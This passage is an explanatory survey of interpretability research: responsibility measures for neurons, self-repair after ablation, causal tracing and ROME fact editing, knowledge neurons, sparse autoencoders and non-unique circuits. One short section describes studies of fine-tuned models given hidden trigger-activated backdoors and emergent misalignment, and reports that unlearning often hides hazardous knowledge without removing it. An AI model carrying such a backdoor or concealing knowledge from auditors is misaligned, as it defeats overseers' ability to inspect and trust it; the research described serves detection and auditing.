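Most predictions don't yet have an explanation of this kind. Communities of up to 128 neurons could account for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, at least four layers on 8.7%, and at least twelve on 3.3%. In a smaller experiment, the real communities covered about 10% of prompts and communities with shuffled members covered about 3%, so chance explains some, but not most, of the coverage. The communities also tend to do simple things. Of those the researchers classified, about 42% complete common phrases, while fewer than 4% retrieve information or calculate.

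The remaining 90% of prompts may depend on larger groups of neurons, but the method could also have missed some small groups. For example, it examined only the last token of each prompt, so it could not find neurons that work together across several words.

### One vote in eleven

Removing one neuron at a time suggests that none of the six is responsible for the word after "an", which can't be right if the group as a whole is. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a way to give each member a share of responsibility even when it isn't necessary. They define the degree of responsibility as

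$$\text{responsibility} = \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change, without changing the outcome, before this one became decisive. If something isn't a cause, its degree is 0.

Their example is an election that a candidate wins 11–0. Changing any single vote would not change the result. But if five of the winner's supporters had voted the other way, the result would have been 6–5, and each of the remaining six votes would have been decisive. So k is 5, and each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. In an actual 6–5 vote, k is 0 for each of the six supporters, so each has a responsibility of 1. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives each voter in a 1001–0 victory a responsibility of 1/501.

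Each of the six winning voters in the 6–5 election has a responsibility of 1, so these numbers are not shares of a total. This lets the measure distinguish cases that Shapley values treat alike. Each neuron has a responsibility of 1/2 in the toy OR network and 1 in the AND network, but a Shapley value of 1/2 in both. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the measure also broadly matches how people assign responsibility.

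To apply it to the six neurons, we must decide how large a divergence counts as a different outcome. Shilov and colleagues treat 0.7 or more as a substantial change. Removing the neurons in layers 5 and 14 produces a divergence of 0.65, just below that threshold, and their results indicate that no other pair produces a larger one. Removing the neuron in layer 12 as well raises the divergence to 2.20. Each of these three neurons therefore becomes decisive once the other two are gone, so k is 2 and each has a responsibility of 1/3.

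If we set the threshold at 0.5 instead, removing the neurons in layers 5 and 14 is enough to cross it. Each is decisive once the other is removed, so each one's responsibility rises to 1/2. We can't determine the other three neurons' responsibility from the published figures.

These degrees also depend on the conditions of the experiment. The divergences are averages over 100 prompts, so the degrees could differ for a particular prompt. Most of the other neurons in the six MLP blocks were also off. In the intact network, some of them might provide further backup, which would lower each neuron's responsibility.

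Chockler and Halpern use a separate measure, the degree of blame, when someone doesn't know all the facts. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, only one has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The one with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each marksman's degree of blame is 1/10, the average of his responsibility across the ten possibilities. An investigator who knows that one of ten neurons was critical, but not which, is in a similar position.

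### When other parts make up for the loss

Removing one part of a network can change what later parts do, unlike in the election, where nobody changes their vote because someone else does. Researchers call the change self-repair when it reduces the damage.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) had a model with 7 billion parameters complete factual statements. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then compared the layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the most likely word. The total effect is how much that score changes once later layers have responded to the replacement. If removing a layer only took away its own contribution, the two effects would match.

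Removing a layer often had a much smaller total effect than the layer's own contribution. After the researchers removed one attention layer, a later one sometimes contributed more. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely word, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost score. At that rate, removing a layer that normally adds 2 to a word's score would lower the score by only about 0.6.

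This model was trained without dropout, which had been a suspected cause because it randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might teach the network to cope with damage.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models when they removed single attention heads on ordinary text. In one example, a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2 because the rest of the network makes up the other 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly between heads and between tokens. Sometimes the rest of the network overcompensated, and the prediction improved.

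Part of this repair comes from normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division makes everything else in it count for more. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after removal, and nothing else responds, the score changes by

$$\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\times \text{original score} \;-\; \frac{S}{S'}\times \text{head's contribution}.$$

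Suppose the original score is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head changes the score by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so the head looks less than half as important as its contribution of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. For one head, on the tokens where it mattered most, the divisor shrank in 91% of cases with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

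Researchers disagree about how much of the remaining repair comes from previously inactive parts. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Three attention heads do much of the copying of the right name. Removing all three changed the model's 2.57-point preference for the right name by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backups too did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each head separately.

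Gong and colleagues prove that when parts are tested one at a time in an intact network, a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part. They therefore ablate each attention head twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and look for heads whose ablation has a larger effect the second time. This method ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. The figure fell to about 40% when they replaced the main heads in the removal step with other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, so the method was detecting backups for the main heads rather than a general reaction to damage.

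Ahmad and colleagues argue that much apparent self-repair comes from some later parts acting as counterweights that always oppose an earlier signal, rather than from anything switching on. If a neuron adds 2 to the right answer's score and a counterweight responds by subtracting 1.4, the net effect is 0.6. Without the neuron, the counterweight has nothing to oppose, so the score falls by 0.6 rather than 2. Rushing and Nanda had already found neurons that behave this way, but doubted that self-repair had a single explanation.

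To test their account, Ahmad and colleagues changed the dose to the neurons that carried the true-or-false signal, and measured how much each later part contributed to the verdict. A backup that switches on after a failure should stay flat and then rise, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion:

$$\text{contribution} = \text{baseline} + \gamma\lambda.$$

A negative γ means that the part opposes the signal. Of the 81 later parts the researchers tested, 68 had a clear slope, which was negative in 52. The lines predicted the response to new doses fairly well. The researchers chose these parts because they promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. But seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small's name-copying task also behaved as counterweights, so some of the backups that look dormant may already have been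 active.

McGrath and colleagues ask whether self-repair makes it unclear which part is responsible, the layer that had the effect in the intact network or the parts that compensate once it is removed. For an output the intact network has already produced, it makes more sense to name the layer, because the other parts had not compensated for anything. An engineer who plans to remove that layer to stop the behaviour also needs to know about the other parts, since they may keep producing it.

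## Can a fact or skill be traced to one layer and changed there?

If a language model gives an outdated fact, retraining the whole model to correct it takes a lot of computation and may change other answers. It would be easier to find the layer that stores the fact and change some of that layer's weights. In 2022 researchers reported that they could do both, but later work showed that how well a fact can be changed at a layer depends little on whether the fact was traced to that layer.

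### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that looks for the places where a network carries a fact. They tested it on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, using 1,000 facts that the model could already complete. One of their examples is "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right answer is "Seattle". The method takes three runs:

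1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save the residual stream's vector at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"). The model loses information about the subject, so "Seattle" becomes less likely.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved vector, at one token and one layer. The rest of the network then runs as usual. They repeat this step for every token and layer.

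The result can be expressed as the share of the lost probability that comes back:

$$\text{share restored} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

If "Seattle" has a probability of 90% in the clean run, 2% in the corrupted run and 46% in the restored run, restoration recovers 44 of the 88 percentage points lost, or half.

On average, noise lowered the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, a loss of about 19 percentage points. Restoring a vector near the end of the network, at the last token of the prompt, recovered much of that loss. This was expected, because the model makes its prediction there. But Meng and colleagues also found a strong effect much earlier, at the last token of the subject. Restoring the stream there at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss.

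The stream at layer 15 contains everything that the earlier layers have added, so the effect of restoring it doesn't show that layer 15 itself recalls the fact. Meng and colleagues therefore also restored the outputs of MLP blocks and attention blocks separately. Restoring a single block's output usually had a negligible effect. They had to restore ten neighbouring MLP blocks at once to recover 6.6 points at the subject's last token, while ten attention blocks recovered only 1.6 points there.

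In another test, Meng and colleagues restored the stream at the subject's last token but held the later MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring the stream at an early layer then no longer helped, but restoring it at a later layer still did. This suggests that the MLP blocks in between add something necessary for the answer. They proposed that these middle blocks gradually add the subject's properties to the stream, and that attention in later layers copies the relevant property to the end of the prompt.

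This pattern is an average, and individual facts can differ. For "Windows Media Player", restoring the stream at "Windows" mattered more than restoring it at "Player", presumably because "Windows" is enough to identify the manufacturer.

### Writing a new fact into one layer

Tracing pointed to a range of layers, but Meng and colleagues conjectured that any one of the middle MLP blocks could store any fact. They tested this by trying to write false facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris, into a single block with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

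ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP block, W, as a memory. The pattern of neuron activations at the subject's last token is the key, k, and the vector that the block adds to the stream is the value, Wk. The researchers first search for a value v* that would make the model answer "Paris". They then change W so that the Space Needle's key, k*, produces v*:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,u^{T}}{u^{T}k_*}, \qquad u = C^{-1}k_*.$$

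C summarises how the block's neurons vary together in ordinary text, and using it helps to limit the effect on other memories.

Suppose there are two neurons and C has no effect, so u = k*. The Space Needle's key is (1, 0) and its value is also (1, 0), where the value's first coordinate stands for "Seattle" and its second for "Paris". To change the value to (0, 1), the edit must add (−1, 1). A subject with the key (0, 1) doesn't overlap with the Space Needle's key, so its value stays the same. But a subject with the key (0.6, 0.8) has an overlap of 0.6, so its value changes by (−0.6, 0.6), and the model may wrongly move that subject towards Paris too.

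Meng and colleagues tried 7,500 such edits on GPT-2 XL, one at a time. Before the edits, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 22% of cases. Afterwards it did so in 100%, and in 96% when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the true answer was more probable in 75% of cases, compared with 78% before. Ordinary training of one layer on the new fact changed the answer just as often, but it reduced the figure for similar subjects to 40%.

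The researchers also compared edits at different layers. On average, edits around layer 18 carried over best to new wordings, and that layer is close to where tracing had found the strongest effects. They took this as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts.

### Where tracing points and where editing works

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues checked whether the match held for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model, and edited each fact separately at nine of its layers. ROME and a related method usually edit layers between 4 and 9, but they traced many facts to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If a fact's location determined where to edit it, ROME should have worked best at the layers where tracing found that fact.

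Stronger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing effects (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

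These percentages make the contrast look larger than it is. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation must have come from failures at the last layer, leaving little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other measures of success and three other editing methods, where the choice of layer typically explained less. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, which seem more likely to depend on location. Across all these tests, tracing explained at most about 3% of the variation beyond what the choice of layer already explained.

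Both papers can be right, partly because Meng and colleagues compared averages. Middle layers can be best on average for both tracing and editing even if tracing a particular fact doesn't show where to edit it. Another reason is that tracing finds where the network carries information about its existing answer, while editing finds where a change can override that answer.

Suppose layers 16 to 20 each add 1 to Seattle's lead over Paris, for a total lead of 5. An edit at layer 6 adds a vector that later layers pass on, raising the score for "Paris" by 10. Seattle's lead is now −5, so the model answers "Paris". Tracing was correct about layers 16 to 20, and the edit worked without changing anything stored in them. Hase and colleagues suggest a similar explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

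They still see some use in tracing, because it drew attention to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average when it uses that token. But a successful edit at one layer is weak evidence that the layer was responsible for the original answer, since the same edit may succeed at almost any layer.

### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for facts in individual neurons. They gave BERT sentences with a missing word, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and used integrated gradients, with zero activation as the baseline, to score each neuron's contribution to the right answer. Neurons that help with grammar could also score highly, so the researchers used several wordings of each fact and kept only the neurons that scored highly for most of them.

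"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" reports an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. This number is partly a product of the method, because the researchers adjusted the cutoff until the average was between two and five. The neurons' effects are more informative. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Setting the most active neurons to zero instead lowered the probability by only 1.5%.

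The neurons were also fairly specific. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts of different kinds shared almost none. But with a 29% fall, most of the probability usually remained. If the model gave "Dublin" a probability of 60%, a typical fall would leave it at about 43%, which might still make it the top answer.

Dai and colleagues then tried to replace facts by changing the vectors that these neurons add to the stream. They subtracted the old answer's word vector from each and added eight times the new answer's. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34% of cases, compared with none when they changed random neurons. ROME later did much better, perhaps because it searches for a vector that produces the new answer and can change the output of every active neuron in the layer.

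Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, doubted that such neurons store facts. They applied Dai and colleagues' method to grammar, using pairs such as "this student" and "these students". The method found one neuron for singular words and another for plural ones, both in BERT's upper layers, where it also finds neurons for facts. Switching off the plural neuron made words such as "these" and "several" less likely. It also made "scattered" less likely, a word that can describe something singular but appears more often with plural nouns.

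The neuron therefore seems to follow which words tend to occur together, not a strict rule of grammar. Switching off the neurons that the method found also had little effect, changing BERT's choice between a correct and an incorrect sentence in at most 5.2% of cases.

ROME had a different weakness, in that its edits could fail when the prompt was reversed or reworded. After one edit, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". In another edit, Niu and colleagues changed the model's answer about whom to see for a toothache from a dentist to a lawyer. When they replaced "toothache" with "tooth pain", the answer was still a dentist.

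Meng and colleagues had warned that their edits work in only one direction, so the Canadian example doesn't show that the edit failed to do what it was designed to do. Niu and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that MLP blocks store patterns of words and not knowledge. Whether they are right depends on how much consistency we require of knowledge. For an engineer, it matters more that an edit can change the answer to one question while another question still elicits the old fact.

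Newer work has found more specific neurons, but not a single place for each fact. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extended the search to a model that processes images as well as text. Switching off the neurons its method chose suppressed the target knowledge more than an earlier method did, but also did more damage to other knowledge. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap traced recalled facts through several paths in the network, which helps explain why they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong.

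### Skipping, swapping and repeating layers

If many layers can store or override a fact, the layers may be partly interchangeable. Sun, Pickett and colleagues tested this in *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) by altering the layers trained language models ran, and their order, without retraining the models. The models still performed fairly well when the researchers skipped a few middle layers or ran them in a different order, but much worse when they changed the first or last few layers. Layer order mattered more for mathematical and reasoning tasks than for other language tasks.

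The middle layers still differed from one another. Replacing all of them with copies of a single middle layer did more damage than shuffling them. Some newer models, such as GLM-5.4, repeat layers, but their developers presumably designed and trained them to work that way.

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), Gromov and colleagues removed blocks of later layers and briefly retrained the models to repair the damage. Scores on question-answering tests fell little until a large fraction of the layers was gone, up to half in some models. The removed layers may still have contributed to the original models, because the retraining changed the remaining layers and the tests covered only some of the models' abilities.

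The residual stream explains why a transformer can survive such changes. Each layer only adds to the stream, so if we skip one, the next still receives everything that the earlier layers added. If A and B are the updates from two neighbouring layers, the two possible orders give

$$h + A(h) + B\big(h + A(h)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad h + B(h) + A\big(h + B(h)\big).$$

When each update is small compared with the stream, whichever of A and B runs first barely changes the other's input. Both results are then close to h + A(h) + B(h), so the order makes little difference. It also helps that neurons write in roughly the same way across most layers, and that later layers can make up for some losses.

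The order does matter when one layer needs another's result. If we swapped the two layers in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example, the neuron would run before the attention head had copied "Nobel", so it would add nothing and the model wouldn't predict "Prize".

This also suggests why the first layers are harder to replace. The token "Needle" starts with a vector for that token alone, and early layers have to combine it with "Space" before later ones can retrieve anything about the building. The entity cells that Yona and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B were almost all in the first six layers, which fits this account. The last layers are hard to replace because they turn what is in the stream into scores for particular words, and few layers remain to correct a mistake.

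The evidence on layer order is less settled than this explanation may suggest. When Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle layer could store a fact, they cited earlier work on BERT as showing that layer order makes little difference. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that arbitrary swaps do great damage, and treat this as a difficulty for their own explanation. The later experiments partly reconcile these views by showing that the damage depends on which layers researchers move and on the model's task.

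### Addition in layer 18

Some skills are much more concentrated. Shilov and colleagues report that Feucht and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that perform base-10 addition, about 0.2% of the layer's 14,336 neurons. The model uses them in ordinary arithmetic and in questions about months, weekdays and hours.

The neurons form groups that respond to numbers in repeating cycles of different lengths. A dial with ten positions shows how cycles can add numbers. Turning it from 0 by 7 and then by 8 takes it once around and leaves it at 5, the last digit of 15. A dial with a longer cycle could distinguish 5 from 15.

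Using base 10 for months is surprising, because months repeat every 12. If someone asks which month comes five months after October, base-10 addition gives 10 + 5 = 15. Another part of the network presumably has to turn 15 into March. So even here, the 28 neurons can be responsible for the addition but not the whole answer. They also depend on earlier layers to supply the two numbers.

Shilov and colleagues' own work supports the finding. When they ranked neurons by gradient times activation on arithmetic prompts, the top 40 included 61% to 93% of the 28. They also searched for communities of neurons without starting from a list of tasks, and found a group of eight for addition. In one prompt, 40 of 43 active cases were at the border, and the model had to fill in the number remaining. It predicted "three" with 88% probability. With the eight neurons switched off, it predicted "four" with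 65% probability.

Those eight neurons were in layers 18 and 19, so the skill isn't entirely in one layer. A separate group of 42 neurons for multiplication was in layers 18 to 21. According to Shilov and colleagues, Nikankin and colleagues (2025) also found small sets of neurons that use rules of thumb for arithmetic, such as detecting whether a number falls within a range. A model may therefore have more than one way to add numbers.

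Addition may be easier to locate than facts because the same operation is useful for many prompts, whereas each fact is useful for only a few. But a widely used skill isn't always in one layer. For example, the six neurons that help to choose the word after "an" are in six different layers. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether verbs agreed with their subjects. They also found small sets of neurons for working out which state a city is in, as one step in a longer chain of reasoning, and could change the model's answer by steering them.

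The addition neurons also fit Sun and colleagues' finding that performance on mathematics depends on the order of layers. A layer that adds two numbers is useful only if earlier layers have supplied both numbers and later layers can use the result.

### Behaviours added by later training

It is easier to find what changed in a network when researchers have a copy from before the change. Developers often take a trained model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in several fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the original model. They used models that other training had deliberately given unusual behaviours:

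- Some had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger.
- Some showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more widely.
- Some had picked up a trait through subliminal learning, from training data that seemed to have nothing to do with it.

The researchers used the comparison to find neurons behind the trained behaviours, and built methods that help an auditor discover such a behaviour from the model's weights. They found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons learned in the original training. A neuron behind a new behaviour may therefore still perform its earlier function, and switching it off could affect both.

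Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, had already found that training on a narrow subject creates strong biases in a model's activations. By comparing these activations with the original model's, researchers could identify the subject with simple tools. Both studies examined models with narrow or deliberate changes, which are probably easier to find. Ordinary training changes many behaviours at once, and an outside investigator may not have a copy of the model from before that training.

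Removing something from a model is harder to confirm. Developers use unlearning methods to make a trained model forget hazardous or private information without retraining it from scratch. Shone and Dunlap concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. The business news site Inc. Russia reports that they examined 23 versions of models after unlearning. On standard tests, the knowledge appeared almost gone. But in 14 of the 23, the model still gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones for most of the questions it could answer before unlearning.

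A fact is hard to remove completely, partly because it usually depends on many neurons that also help with other tasks, so removing it could damage useful abilities. The results cover particular models and methods, and don't prove that complete removal is impossible. But they mean that a company can't prove a model has lost someone's personal data just by showing that the model no longer gives the right answer.

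## Is there a better unit than the neuron or the layer?

Researchers found that facts and skills involve many neurons. From 2023, the most common response was to keep looking for parts they could name, but among features instead of neurons. A second network learns these features from the first network's activations. Each feature has its own direction in the space of those activations, so it can involve many neurons at once.

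### A dictionary of features

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder. It takes a vector x, such as the residual stream after layer 8, and rewrites it in two steps:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first step gives every feature in a large dictionary an activation, which is zero for most of them. The second multiplies each active feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results, to rebuild x. Training adjusts both steps to lower the loss

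$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises feature activity, so that the vector is rebuilt from only a few features. λ sets the balance between the two. Some versions replace the second term with a rule that keeps only the largest activations.

Dictionary learning is meant to recover the overlapping directions that a network would use if the superposition hypothesis is right. In the pentagon example, where two neurons stored five concepts, an ideal dictionary would list all five directions. If the two neurons had activations of 0.31 and 0.95, the dictionary would give "music" an activation of 1 and the other four concepts an activation of 0.

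*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 coordinates. The largest dictionary has 98,304 features, about 44 of which are active at a time. A researcher can try to name each of those 44 by reading the passages that activate it, which is much easier than making sense of 768 coordinates.

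These features describe activations at one point in the network, but a behaviour depends on how parts at different points interact, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes. Researchers therefore also use transcoders, which learn to predict an MLP block's output from its input. The loss is similar, but the target is the block's output instead of x. A transcoder's features can then replace the block's neurons.

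### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a transcoder with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model first worked out that the state was Texas or had memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

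To find out, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which others on this prompt:

1. They replaced the model's MLP neurons with transcoder features. They kept the original attention patterns and added error terms for whatever the features failed to reproduce.
2. They traced contributions back from "Austin" and deleted features and connections that contributed little.
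3. They grouped related features by hand, so that several features about Texas became one "Texas" group.
4. They changed these groups' activations in the original model to test what the graph predicted.

In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, while "capital" features activated a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals. Together, the "Texas" features and this group promoted "Austin". The "Dallas" features also connected directly to "Austin", so the model seems to have used both the two-step route and the shortcut.

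The tests supported the two-step route. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected "say a capital", and the model output other state capitals. The researchers also suppressed the "Texas" features and turned on "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model output "Sacramento". As with the entity cells, suppression meant pushing activations to a negative multiple of their normal values, but an arbitrary disturbance would be unlikely to produce the capital of California.

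Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model did. Almost every prompt involved several routes. When they asked the model which sport Michael Jordan plays, for example, one route to "basketball" depended on features for Jordan and another on the word "sport", which promoted sports in general. They expect better methods to replace the cross-layer transcoders they used, and warn that failing to find a dangerous mechanism would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

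### Do larger dictionaries find the true features?

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of items that can't be broken down further. Some researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would be canonical. Feature splitting was an early reason for doubt. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic reported a feature for text in Base64. In a larger dictionary, three features replaced it, one for letters, one for digits and one for Base64 that encodes ordinary text. The features that represent Base64 therefore depend on the size of the dictionary.

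Leask and colleagues compared two dictionaries by moving features from one with 1,536 entries into one with 768. Some features, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure", made the smaller dictionary better at rebuilding activations, so they must have added information it lacked. In all, 657 of the 1,536 features had no close match in the smaller dictionary, which was therefore incomplete. Other features made the rebuilding worse because they duplicated information the smaller dictionary already contained.

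A larger dictionary can also merge concepts, because merging lowers the loss. Suppose a network represents "blue" with the direction (1, 0) and "square" with (0, 1), so a blue square gives the vector (1, 1). Separate features for "blue" and "square" would each need an activation of 1, giving a total penalty of 2λ. A single "blue square" feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71) rebuilds the same vector with an activation of 1.41, so the penalty is 1.41λ. If the network uses six concepts, three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might have one feature for each concept, while a large one might have nine, one for each combination of colour and shape.

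Leask and colleagues found signs of such merging in GPT-2 small. They trained another sparse autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features to see whether 2,304 items could rebuild them. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into items for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Each feature used about four items on average. The items accounted for 55% of the variation in the features' directions, so they missed much of what distinguished the features. Even so, a feature with a clear name such as "Einstein" may not be a basic unit.

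The features a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on its random starting weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in those weights. Two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on the same MLP block of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose saw the same problem in three language models, although one older type of autoencoder was more stable.

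### Features in a network that has learned nothing

Adebayo and colleagues showed that some saliency maps look convincing even after the network's weights are scrambled. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders. They randomized the weights of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, then trained autoencoders on the models' activations.

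They then had one language model describe each feature and tested whether a model could use the description to tell which tokens activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained one. The scores fell almost to chance when the researchers gave each token a new random starting vector each time it appeared. The gap between random and trained networks was clearer in smaller models, and *Towards Monosemanticity* had found a clear difference in a one-layer model.

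The likely reason is that even a random network passes on information about which word it has received. A feature that responds only to the word "cat" is easy to describe, whether or not the network has learned anything about cats. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests they represent something more abstract. The trained features may well be real, but a good description alone doesn't show that a feature reflects something the network learned.

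### Two explanations for one network

Connecting the units into a circuit doesn't guarantee a single answer either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

The researchers found 85 circuits that could each compute XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logical operations such as AND and OR. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent interpretations, or about 45,500 in all, and most were incompatible with one another.

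A simple network of our own shows how two explanations can both work. It has four hidden neurons, and its answer is 1 if the output is above 0.5:

$$\text{output} = n_1 - 2n_2 + n_3 + n_4.$$

| Inputs a, b | n₁ = a + b | n₂ = max(0, a + b − 1) | n₃ = max(0, a − b) | n₄ = max(0, b − a) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
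| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we keep only the first two neurons, the outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the circuit computes "at least one input, but not both". If we keep only the last two, we get the same outputs, but the circuit computes "a without b, or b without a". The two circuits share no neurons and use different steps, so someone who found only one of them could account for every output and still miss the other circuit.

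Méloux and colleagues repeated their experiment with networks of different sizes. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the typical number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, perhaps because fewer neurons were available for each operation. These networks are all tiny, so the numbers don't transfer to language models. But the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem also occurs with a more realistic task.

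### Does an explanation have to be the only one?

Defenders of features can reply that a description may be useful without being the only correct one. Leask and colleagues themselves recommend trying dictionaries of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose describe a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not a complete list of what the model uses. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics start from different quantities but make the same predictions.

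Other evidence suggests that dictionaries differ less than the 30% figure implies. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a new training run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict the next token. Unstable features had little effect individually, and most responded to rare details of wording or spelling. Many of them also seemed to be different ways of dividing up the same small group of directions, just as different pairs of axes on a sheet of paper can each describe every point on it. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a related finding that features cover similar spaces even in different language models.

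This is a good reply for someone who wants to predict or control a model. It works less well for deciding which part was responsible, because explanations that fit the same outputs can disagree about what would happen if a part were missing. In our XOR network, the explanation that uses only the last two neurons implies that removing n₂ should do no harm, but removing it raises the output for (1, 1) from 0 to 2, which is wrong. The other explanation implies that removing n₁ should break the network, but the answers all stay correct. Each circuit is sufficient, but neither fully describes the intact network. Some explanations may therefore seem equally good only because the tests were too easy.

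### Back to ordinary neurons

One argument for features was that they made circuits smaller. If a behaviour involves thousands of neurons but only a hundred features, the features are easier to study, whether or not they are unique. Arora and colleagues found that much of this advantage came from how researchers had compared features with neurons.

Earlier studies had often compared features with the coordinates of an MLP block's output, which mix the contributions of all its neurons. Arora and colleagues used the activations of the neurons themselves, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They then replaced integrated gradients with an attribution method called RelP, which closed most of the remaining gap. RelP holds some parts of the calculation, such as the factor 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) in SiLU, fixed at their values on the current input. It can then assign credit in one pass back through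 the network, whereas integrated gradients took ten in these experiments.

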